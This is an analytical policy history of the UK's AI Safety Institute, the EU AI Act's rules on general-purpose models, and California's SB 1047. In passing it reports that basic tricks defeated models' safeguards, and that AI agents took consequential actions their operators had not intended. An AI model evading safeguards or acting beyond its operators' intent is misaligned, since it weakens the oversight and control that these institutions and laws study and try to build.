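Special treatment on pay and hiring explains less than one might expect. The June announcement promised the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, but in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), Hogarth wrote that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government", including Treasury controls on spending and the department's policy on conflicts of interest. Seven weeks later, in the second report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), he wrote that the hardest challenge so far was persuading leading researchers to join, and admitted that the government could not match industry salaries.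 The institute now pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000, which is high for the civil service, so it has evidently gained some latitude on pay. In 2023 it relied more on flexible staffing arrangements. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford, the founders of one nonprofit came on secondment, and outside organisations did part of the technical work.

### Hiring the expertise

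Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three years in June to over 50 in early September and 150 at the end of October. The measure is flattering because a few senior recruits can raise it a lot. In February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers with 168 years of experience between them, or about seven years each. At the same ratio, the September team would have been about seven people and the October team about twenty.

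These people joined after the window opened, but they had built their expertise earlier. Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI in October, had written a doctoral thesis on AI governance in 2019. ARC Evals, one of the first partner organisations, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. RAND was another partner, and Hogarth's first report named RAND's Jeff Alstott as a collaborator twelve days before he presented the 10²⁶ threshold to the US Senate. The British government started with almost no expertise of its own and drew on a small field that had been at work for years, including some of the people who were advising Washington.

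### Getting access to the models

The companies' June promise was vague, and the negotiations that followed were difficult. According to TIME, officials asked for the model weights, which would have allowed deeper study than exchanging text with a model. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property. Officials then realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request, and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. In an interview for TIME's *Ian Hogarth* two months after the promise, Hogarth would not say what kind of access, if any, the government had secured.

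The two sides also had to agree on secrecy. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the institute's tests, because a company that could watch the tests might adjust a model to pass them. The testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that they were able to work around that limit because a model that can give detailed experimental advice about a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one.

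On 8 November, a week after the summit, Clifford told a parliamentary committee that the access agreements with the three companies were still under negotiation. Emran Mian, a senior official at the department, said that the institute was not yet fully operational. On 5 February 2024, 287 days after the funding and 232 days after his own appointment, Hogarth announced in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that testing before release had begun. TIME later identified one of the early models as Google's Gemini Ultra, in which the testers found no significant new risks. The first published results came out on 20 May 2024 in the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024). They covered models already on the market and showed that even basic tricks could defeat those models' safeguards.

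Setting up the institute therefore took about six months, and making it useful took at least three more.

### The Bletchley summit

According to Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023), Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat, took charge of the preparations on 10 August. That left them 83 days before the summit. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Clifford explained the hurry by saying that training GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million and that he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. Nobody could predict what those models would be able to do.

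On the first day, the taskforce opened the discussions with ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. All 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. (TIME counts 29 signatories, probably because it includes the EU.) The declaration describes frontier AI, its risks and how governments might work together on them, but creates no formal obligations. The countries also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who published an interim version in May 2024.

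In their main commitment, made on the second day in a session without China, nine of the companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for extreme risks before release. Seven of them had made voluntary commitments at the White House in July, and the other two were the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's AI company. The July commitments already included outside testing, so the new element was government participation.

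### Criticism and replies

The summit had many critics before it began. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, reported complaints about a "narrow cast list" and a doom-laden focus on hypothetical dangers, but said Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead. At the November hearing, the Labour MP Dawn Butler told the officials that some organisations felt left out.

Mian replied that the supposed split between groups worried about present harms and groups worried about extinction was "massively oversold", and that the published list of civil society guests did not fit it. Clifford pointed out that one demonstration had dealt with bias by showing that a model gave less ambitious advice when given cues that the user was working class. These replies answer the charge that the summit ignored everyday harms, but Clifford agreed that it had concentrated on catastrophic risk. The institute's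 record of staffing its work on social harms is also mixed. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the subject whose appointment Hogarth had announced in October, had left by February. The institute then hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its research on effects on society.

Commentators viewed the summit more favourably afterwards. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, noted that prominent guests had attended and that Sunak had withstood the controversy over inviting China. Ciaran Martin, in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, judged that the summit had moved the world forward on AI safety.

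The objection to voluntary access has held up better. Clifford told the committee that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had signed in good faith. By early 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release, so the companies did cooperate. But the institute often didn't publish its results or say whether a company had acted on them. Irving told TIME that an institute in a purely voluntary system can hardly avoid having to stay on good terms with the companies.

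### The institute and the missing law in 2026

The institute has outlasted the government that founded it. Labour won the 2024 election and renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. According to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026), in July 2026 the government abolished the technology department and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. A month later de Zoete returned as the institute's director.

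By May 2026 the institute had about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. That spring it also found that OpenAI and Anthropic models could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network much faster than a skilled person, who would need about 20 hours. In September the AI minister cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). That is a twelvefold increase over 18 months, and most of the newest models were ahead of the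 trend. He also listed the institute among the organisations whose AI agents had recently taken consequential actions that their operators had not intended.

Legislation has moved far more slowly. Before the election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A security package that month included changes to existing laws and new arrangements for responding to incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). In November *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) listed ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models or to stop them. If Sunak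 had insisted on such powers in 2023, Britain might still be waiting for its institute. But an institute that works well without them also makes it easier for ministers to delay legislation.

| | |
|---|---|
| Opened | 24 April 2023 (funding of the taskforce); 24 May if counted from the Downing Street meeting |
| Closed | 2 November 2023 (launch of the institute), after 192 days |
| Lead times, government advisers | Text: about six weeks for the taskforce, none for a testing institute; organisational model: about three years; relationships: in place by April 2023, start unknown |
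| Lead times, Hogarth | Text: none; people: about five years; relationship: unknown |
| Reaction times | Three AI companies: 49 days (public access pledge); Hogarth: 55 days (call for recruits) |
| Who changed the result | Clifford: the taskforce's design (moderate evidence). Company heads: the turn towards safety (moderate evidence). Hogarth and Rajkumar: the research team (strong evidence). De Zoete: the summit and institute (moderate evidence, mostly his official biography) |
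| What survives today | The institute, under a new name and in the Cabinet Office, with voluntary access to models; no statutory power to demand access or stop a model |

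## The last month of negotiation on the EU AI Act, November to December 2023

On 10 November 2023, eight days after the Bletchley summit closed, the European Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting on the EU's AI Act. The meeting was about general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which most people in the debate still called foundation models. France, Germany and Italy had just opposed any binding rules for these models. Four weeks later, the Parliament and the member governments agreed on binding duties for the companies that develop them, with extra duties for developers of the most powerful models.

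### How a trilogue works

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, must then adopt the same text. The treaties allow up to three readings, but small teams from the three institutions usually settle the wording in a trilogue, a closed negotiation that the treaties do not mention. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI in the EU* (Wang, 2025) cites research showing that nearly 90% of such laws in the 2009–2014 parliamentary term passed at first reading, mainly because of trilogues. The trilogue deal is in effect the final decision, since the Parliament approved without changes 96% of the compromises that trilogues produced between 1999 and 2007.

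Two members, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, led the Parliament's side as co-rapporteurs. Spain, which held the Council's rotating six-month presidency, spoke for the governments and could offer only what their ambassadors had authorised in a negotiating mandate. Staff prepared the text in technical meetings between the political sessions.

Spain's presidency of the EU Council ended on 31 December, and voters would elect a new Parliament in June 2024. In *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, the lawyers Kohn and van Neerven (2023) estimated that negotiators had until around February to reach a deal, because the remaining formalities would take months. IAPP (2023), the association of privacy professionals, expected a missed deadline to delay the Act by at least another year, with a new Parliament, new commissioners and Hungary in the presidency. The final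 trilogue was set for 6 December.

In Howlett's terms, this was a routine political window, and its closing date was known to everyone months ahead. The deadline put more pressure on Spain and the Parliament's negotiators, who wanted credit for passing the law, than on a government that disliked the rules on AI models and could accept a delay.

### From no rules to two tiers

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose and imposed the heaviest duties on high-risk uses such as hiring or policing. It had no rules for models without a single purpose, which did not fit this scheme. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency added an article that left this gap mostly in place. The draft imposed duties only when someone used a general-purpose system for a purpose the Act already covered.

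France reversed this in June 2022, when it held the presidency. Its draft applied some of the high-risk duties to any general-purpose system that might be put to a high-risk use. France had therefore written the first real rules on general-purpose systems before it led the opposition in November 2023.

Google objected in July 2022 that some of these duties were unworkable for a developer who could not foresee how customers would use a system. The US government made a similar argument in October. The Council's negotiating position of 6 December 2022, drafted under the Czech presidency, kept the principle but left the Commission to specify the duties within 18 months of the law taking effect. Kohn and van Neerven describe the Czech text as stricter than the French one, while Wang sees a retreat. Wang's reading is more convincing, because the duties would have had no practical content until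 the Commission specified them.

The French draft included rules for general-purpose AI more than five months before ChatGPT launched, although a common account, given by IAPP in 2026, attributes their inclusion to that launch. ChatGPT mainly affected the Parliament, which had not yet settled its position. In early 2023 the co-rapporteurs proposed classifying as high-risk any system that wrote complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German conservative member, objected that this would cover many harmless activities. Members reported 67 meetings with outside interests about AI that March, the most in any month, according to *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

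The Parliament then took a different approach in the text it adopted on 14 June 2023. Its new Article 28b applied to every foundation model, whatever its use. It required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, meet standards for training data, and write documentation for the companies that built on their models. Developers of generative models also had to disclose that content was AI-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Corporate Europe Observatory counts this version as a success for the lobbyists, because the models escaped the high-risk category. Wang considers it the strictest text of the process, because it replaced a promise of future rules with duties.

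In October, negotiators discussed a tiered approach, with light duties for most foundation models and heavier ones for a top tier. Details became public on 17 October. The top tier would face regular checks by outside auditors, and The Future Society, a nonprofit working on AI governance, estimated that about ten providers would fall into it. The trilogue of 24 October ended without agreement on models (Council of the EU, 2023), but the tiered approach looked like the probable compromise.

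On 5 November Spain circulated a draft that would require all developers to document their models and show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess systemic risks (risks that could affect society as a whole) and submit to audits. The Parliament had already given up equal duties for all foundation models. The main remaining disagreement was over who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it later, while the Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act.

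### From the walkout to the joint paper

On Thursday 9 November, the three governments objected to the tiers at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party, a committee of national officials. They wanted codes of conduct instead of legal duties. The next day, Spain's negotiators met the Parliament's team without a clear mandate. The Parliament's representatives left the room together, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Kohn and van Neerven report that the meeting ended two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

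Kai Zenner, who advised Voss on digital policy, was among those who left. The following Wednesday, he told IAPP that he would have given the Act a "0% or 10% chance" when he left, and that he now put it at 50%. Tudorache told the same outlet that policing, enforcement and foundation models were linked and that negotiators would have to solve them together. On 15 November, Benifei suggested that the Act could leave the rules on foundation models to a future EU body and later legislation, though he said this was not what the Parliament wanted.

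On 18 November Italy, France and Germany circulated a two-page paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). It proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a model card, a document in which a developer would describe a model's size, intended use, limitations and test results. A governance body could check the cards. The EU could introduce penalties only after an observation period, repeated uncorrected breaches and an impact assessment. The paper explicitly opposed two tiers.

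The governments' main argument was that risk lies "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". On this view, a model that drafts emails does no harm until somebody uses it to reject job applicants, and the Act already regulated that use. Rules for models would therefore burden young European companies without making anyone safer. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) replied that a flaw in a widely used model spreads into every product built on it. If the law does not cover the model, thousands of small businesses and public agencies have to answer for faults they did not cause and may be unable to repair. This reply is persuasive for defects such as bias or poor security, which only the developer can properly fix.

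In a report carried by Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), Reuters expected the paper to speed up the talks, but an unnamed Parliament official told Euractiv (2023) that it was "a declaration of war".

France, Germany and Italy needed one more government to join them to be able to block the Act. The Council adopts most laws by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority needs at least four governments representing 35% of the population, and the three countries have about 47% between them.

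### The compromise and the 37 hours of talks

The Commission produced a compromise on 19 November, a day after the joint paper. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and adopted the three governments' proposal for model cards, but kept the two tiers. Extra monitoring duties would apply to models posing a systemic risk, which would initially be identified by training compute. Wang gives the cut-off in this text as 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the executive order Biden had signed 20 days earlier. The codes became non-binding guidance on how to comply, and the text did not mention penalties.

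Members of the Parliament met the Council and the Commission on 21 November, and the compromise became the basis for further talks but did not produce a quick agreement. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, Spain said at a technical meeting on 27 November that it would go no further than codes of conduct. The Parliament's team accepted codes as an addition but insisted on basic duties for all models, and on binding rules about testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact for the riskiest models.

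On 1 December the ambassadors approved a revised mandate. According to Table.Media, France still opposed tough rules while other countries were somewhat more flexible, and Spain was confident of winning back all three objectors. The presidency's compromise proposal, published by the Council of the EU, contained "only very limited obligations" and codes of practice. It identified systemic risk by training compute and the number of business users.

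The last trilogue began at three in the afternoon on Wednesday 6 December. IAPP reported that the Council's website briefly announced a deal before one had been reached. The negotiators settled the rules for AI models during a 22-hour first session, then stopped at one o'clock on Thursday afternoon. They resumed at nine on Friday morning and finished shortly before midnight, after more than 37 hours of talks. Friday's session was mostly about police use of AI, where Agence Europe thought the Council had the stronger position. The Council won exceptions to the ban on identifying people in real time in public by their faces or other physical features.

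The rules on models changed as follows:

| Text | Models covered | Main duties | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, 14 June | All foundation models | Risk reduction, data standards, documentation; summary of copyrighted training data for generative models | Binding |
| Spain, 5 November | All, with a top tier still to be defined | Documentation and copyright; for the top tier, registration, risk assessment and audits | Binding |
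| France, Germany and Italy, 18 November | All, without tiers | Model cards | Codes of conduct, no penalties at first |
| Commission, 19 November | All, with a top tier above 10²⁶ operations | Model cards; extra monitoring for the top tier | Duties in the Act, penalties not mentioned |
| Spain, for the last trilogue | All, with a top tier set by compute and business users | "Very limited" duties | Duties in the Act, with codes of practice |
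| Agreement, 8 December | All, with a top tier above 10²⁵ operations; open-source models outside that tier largely exempt | Documentation, copyright policy and a summary of training content; for the top tier, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity and energy reporting | Binding, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

### The 10²⁵ threshold

Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations (a figure that Agence Europe and Wang both mistake for a computing speed) made the rule ten times stricter, and the difference mattered immediately. If 10²⁶ was about five times the computation behind GPT-4, as the law journal article on compute thresholds estimated, then GPT-4 took roughly

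10²⁶ ÷ 5 = 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The cut-off the Commission proposed on 19 November would have excluded the world's best-known model from the top tier, but the final cut-off included it.

The Commission said it chose the figure to capture the current generation of frontier models, according to a garbled copy of a news report on techcom.pages.dev. According to the same report, the Commission also said that negotiators never discussed whether particular models such as GPT-4 would qualify. They may not have named any, but anyone choosing a figure for that purpose could hardly have ignored GPT-4.

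A model could also enter the top tier without crossing the threshold. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), which relays a Euractiv report, describes an annex of further criteria, including a model's parameters and its number of business users. The Commission's new AI Office could use these to designate a model below the cut-off, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. This partly answers the objection that computation is a poor measure of danger, but it relies on officials noticing dangerous models below the cut-off.

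### Whether the Parliament gave way

Wang's undergraduate thesis at Peking University is the most detailed academic reconstruction of these events. Wang uses process tracing, which reconstructs the chain of causes in a single case and checks each link against documents. Wang concludes that the legislators resisted intense lobbying until June 2023 and then gave way sharply, leaving a system close to the flexible arrangements that companies had wanted. On the night of the deal, Agence Europe reported nearly the opposite, that the Parliament's approach to models seemed to have prevailed.

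They disagree mainly because they start from different dates. Wang is right that the Parliament gave up a good deal from its June position. Most models had only documentation and copyright duties, and the required assessment of effects on fundamental rights was gone. Most open-source developers had an exemption, and a company could test its own model instead of using outside experts.

The three governments, however, gave way on three points from their joint paper of 18 November. They had opposed tiers, legal duties for models and early penalties, and the agreement contained all three. The codes they had wanted remained, but as a way for companies to show that they were following the law. Fortune (2023) reported that a company that did not sign up would have to prove its compliance to the Commission another way. The Parliament also kept two duties that large companies had fought: publishing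 a summary of training content and reporting energy use.

The timing Wang cites is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Parliament's retreat began after June, when Mistral and Aleph Alpha started lobbying in earnest, but the trilogue also began in June, and the Parliament would have had to compromise with the Council in any case. It had accepted tiers by October, before the three governments revolted. The text then grew stricter between 19 November and 8 December, so although the start-ups may well explain the November crisis, they do not explain why it ended with binding rules.

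### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Mistral, a Paris company founded in the spring of 2023, raised €105 million within four weeks and had about 18 employees that autumn. Its adviser and shareholder Cédric O had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs, and according to Wang he had favoured stronger AI regulation while in office. By June 2023 he and two others had initiated an open letter, signed by some 150 European companies, warning that the Parliament's text would drive innovation abroad. In October he said the Act could kill Mistral. Both O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sat on the French government's AI committee, and Mistral's leaders attended a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron in June.

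Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, had similar access. Wang, drawing on work by the campaign group LobbyControl, counts 12 meetings between the company and senior German politicians from June to November, including one with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended a cabinet meeting in August. Ministers went one by one through the company's objections to regulating models.

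The wording of the joint paper does not prove that either start-up inspired it, because larger companies had already made the same argument. Microsoft had asked the Commission in March to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and OpenAI had argued for this before ChatGPT came out. But the governments' explanations point to the start-ups. France and Germany argued that home-grown companies such as Mistral would suffer, which they could not have said of Google. Wang compares three possible reasons for the start-ups' success and rejects the idea that they had better arguments or tactics, since the American companies used much the same ones. The start-ups also had privileged access at home and could claim to represent Europe's technological independence.

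Corporate Europe Observatory treats the start-ups' campaign as support for Big Tech, but there are reasons for caution about this claim. Their interests certainly overlapped. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was a major investor in Mistral, whose founders had worked at Google and Meta. But companies can share interests without coordinating, and a small company has its own reasons to fear compliance costs.

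Without Mistral, France might still have objected, because it wanted its own AI industry, but it would have had a much weaker case to put to Germany. The two companies were largely responsible for the joint paper. They had less effect on the final text, where they gained an exemption for most open-source models and a threshold high enough to leave Mistral's models of the time in the lighter tier.

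### The American companies

Large American companies had far more meetings in Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament registered in 2023, up to 12 October. Of these, 185 were with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings: 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions.

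The three companies got only some of what they wanted. Google and Microsoft wanted to remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material, but it stayed in the Act. All three companies resisted reporting on environmental impact, and at best they got part of what they wanted. Microsoft also wanted references to independent experts deleted, and the US government suggested in August that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. The final text allowed internal testing, which matches these two requests quite closely.

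Google and Microsoft disagreed about the tiers. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) called for negotiators to reject the proposed tier for systems "at scale" and warned that thresholds might be poor measures of risk in such a young field. Microsoft had written to governments on 13 October, four days before the tiers became public, asking them to regulate only the most capable models, identified by a compute threshold. The agreement resembles Microsoft's proposal more than Google's, but the resemblance is weak evidence of Microsoft's influence because the American order had made such a threshold familiar by November.

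### Campaigners, scientists, staff and the presidency

Civil society groups and scientists mostly arrived late in the month. Amnesty International urged France, Germany and Italy on 27 November not to jeopardise the Act. The next day a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that a law without foundation models would be "a historic failure". Germany seemed more flexible than France by 1 December, but three days is a short time for a letter to change a government's position, and the Parliament and Spain were also pressing Germany. The groups got the binding rules they asked for, but the Parliament had defended such rules since June, so they probably strengthened its resolve more than they changed the text.

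Zenner's role as a witness is better documented than any influence he had on the text. His account of the walkout is one of the few by someone who was in the room. The early objections of his employer, Voss, are consistent with the Parliament's decision to drop the high-risk label. But Voss was one of several members negotiating for the political groups, and neither Zenner's interview nor the published drafts link Zenner to a particular clause.

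The Spanish presidency and the Commission have stronger claims. Spain had championed the tiers, kept the talks going after it lost its mandate, and got a new mandate from the ambassadors five days before the final session. The Commission wrote the compromise that combined the tiers with the codes, and Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out* described the agreed approach as close to that text. The Parliament contributed by being ready to leave without a deal, as it had shown on 10 November.

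It is less clear why Spain, which had offered only codes on 27 November, accepted binding duties ten days later. The simplest explanation is the approaching deadline. A trade is also plausible, because the Parliament won on models in the first session and yielded on policing in the second, and Tudorache had said that the issues were linked. However, the press accounts establish only the order of events.

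### Approval by the governments

France and Germany kept arguing for looser rules in January 2024. Germany agreed to support the deal on 30 January, after the liberal party in its governing coalition dropped its objections. France followed once it had secured regular updates of the threshold and a reference to protecting business secrets. The definition of systemic risk did not change. The ambassadors approved the agreement unanimously on 2 February. The French finance ministry explained its support by saying "we have been heard" (Agence Europe, *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*).

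The Council gave the Act its final approval on 21 May 2024. In its 2025 proposal to amend the Act, the European Commission confirmed that the duties for general-purpose models already applied. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been in the Act from the beginning.

| | |
|---|---|
| Opened | 10 November 2023 (the Parliament's walkout); 14 June 2023 if counted from the start of the trilogue |
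| Closed | 8 December 2023 (political agreement), after 28 days |
| Lead times, Parliament | Text: nearly seven months for separate duties on foundation models; people: over a year; relationship: formal party to the talks |
| Lead times, Mistral and Aleph Alpha | Text: none; people: about seven months for Mistral as a company, longer for Aleph Alpha; relationships: about five months, longer through Cédric O |
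| Lead times, American companies | Text: nearly 16 months (Google's objections), four weeks (Microsoft's compute threshold); people and relationships: over two years |
| Reaction times | Mistral: 6 days (public statement); three governments: 8 days (joint paper); Commission: 9 days (compromise); Amnesty: 17 days; AI experts: 18 days |
| Who changed the result | Parliament: binding duties (strong evidence). Commission and Spain: the two tiers and the role of the codes (strong evidence). Mistral and Aleph Alpha: the joint paper (moderate to strong evidence), the open-source exemption (moderate evidence). American companies: internal testing (moderate evidence). Campaigners and scientists: support for the Parliament's position (weak evidence) |
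| What survives today | The duties for general-purpose models, the two tiers and the 10²⁵ threshold |

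## California's SB 1047 and its veto, 2024

On 7 February 2024, two months after the EU's negotiators agreed on the AI Act, state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California. It would have made the developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in the state, so the law would have reached most of the leading American developers. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, after more than six months of hearings and amendments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

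### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, with computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model counted as the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million.

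The two main tests give the same result only at a price of

$10⁸ ÷ 10²⁶ operations = $1 per 10¹⁸ operations.

If computing cost half as much, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $50 million, below the bill's $100 million threshold, and the duties would apply only from 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The cost test would therefore have kept universities and small companies out of the bill as prices fell, but it would also have released later models as capable as those covered earlier. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operation thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds could have changed only with inflation. According to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, no existing model had reached the $100 million threshold when the Assembly voted.

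The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which it defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; damage on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision, in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them; and other harms of comparable gravity. Harm did not count if the model only gave out information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

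### Duties and liability

The bill required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Biden's order had only required companies to report such things to the government.

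From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement for the state attorney general. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, protected employees who reported dangers, and started planning for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

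Liability depended on whether the developer had taken "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, meaning the care a careful person would have taken in the same position. No single factor was conclusive, but a court would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

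The attorney general could seek a civil penalty if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also claim damages, or ask a court to stop a violation before it hurt anyone. Victims kept any existing right to sue.

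### From outline to final passage

Wiener was discussing AI safety with specialists by March 2023. That September he published an outline to attract co-sponsors, in the form of a nonbinding bill that declared the legislature's intentions.

The version he introduced in February was stricter than the final one in an important respect. Foley's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a law firm's summary, describes a "positive safety determination", in which a developer had to state a reasonable belief that its model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to one, allowing for error and later modifications. This is hard to establish, because a test that finds no such capability may have been a poor test. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*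 (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, shows that the bill already included a new state oversight body and the public cluster.

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). Wiener added the $100 million test in June to exempt smaller developers. The Assembly's appropriations committee took up the bill on 15 August. Its chair, Buffy Wicks, opened the session by announcing 315 Senate bills for decision, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024). The committee approved SB 1047 with major amendments.

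According to the legislature's record, the Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate accepted the amended text by 30 to 9 the next day. Other sources give different counts. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the first vote as 49 to 15, while LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill* gives it as 41 to 9. A second release from the senator, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gives the final vote as 29 to 9. The differences probably arise because members can add or change votes after the presiding officer announces a result.

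### What the sponsors had prepared

In California, a bill's sponsors include outside groups that help a legislator write and promote it. Three such groups sponsored SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the nonprofit that organised the May 2023 statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Economic Security California Action campaigns against concentrated economic power. Encode is an advocacy group founded by young people.

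The September outline is the earliest public text, and it does not show who contributed which idea. But the public computing cluster and an early section on uniform prices for computing seem closer to the concerns of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, than to those of people worried about biological weapons. When the Assembly passed the bill, the group's Teri Olle complained that large technology companies had "put profits over the public interest" (Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024)).

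The sponsors had a complete bill, an experienced legislator to carry it, and an argument suited to wavering members. LAist reported that Wiener presented the bill as a way to require the safety testing that companies had already promised Biden and other leaders. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did former OpenAI employees. Elon Musk also supported it, probably through his connection with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and has advised Musk's AI company. Devon Mathis, a Republican member, spoke for the bill on the Assembly floor and warned of failing power grids and water systems.

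### The August amendments

Anthropic set out its terms on 23 July in a "support if amended" letter to Wicks. Anthropic (2024) argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe, so a state agency that prescribed methods might well prescribe the wrong ones. The company wanted developers to choose their own precautions, publish them truthfully, and share liability if poor precautions led to a catastrophe. It also named the sections it wanted changed, so its requests are unusually easy to compare with the final text.

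| Change in August | What Anthropic had asked for | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The planned Frontier Model Division disappears; an existing agency updates the compute thresholds | Both | Close, though a new nine-member board would approve the agency's rules |
| "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance" that a model is safe | A reasonable care test | Close |
| The quality of a safety protocol counts in judging reasonable care | The same | Exact |
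| Civil penalties require harm or an imminent threat | Enforcement before harm only for missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partial, as the attorney general could still seek court orders earlier |
| The penalty for perjury disappears | The same | Exact |
| The section on uniform prices disappears | The same | Exact |
| Developers publish redacted protocols | Publication instead of filing with the Division | Close, with a copy for the attorney general |
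| Further training creates a new model only above $10 million | A limit of $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever was higher | Partial |

Wiener kept four other provisions that Anthropic wanted to change or remove. Anthropic asked for 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours. It also wanted to remove the protection for contractors' employees who reported dangers, the open-ended category of "other grave harms", and the identity checks on cloud customers. The identity checks reportedly worried Amazon, a cloud provider and a major investor in Anthropic.

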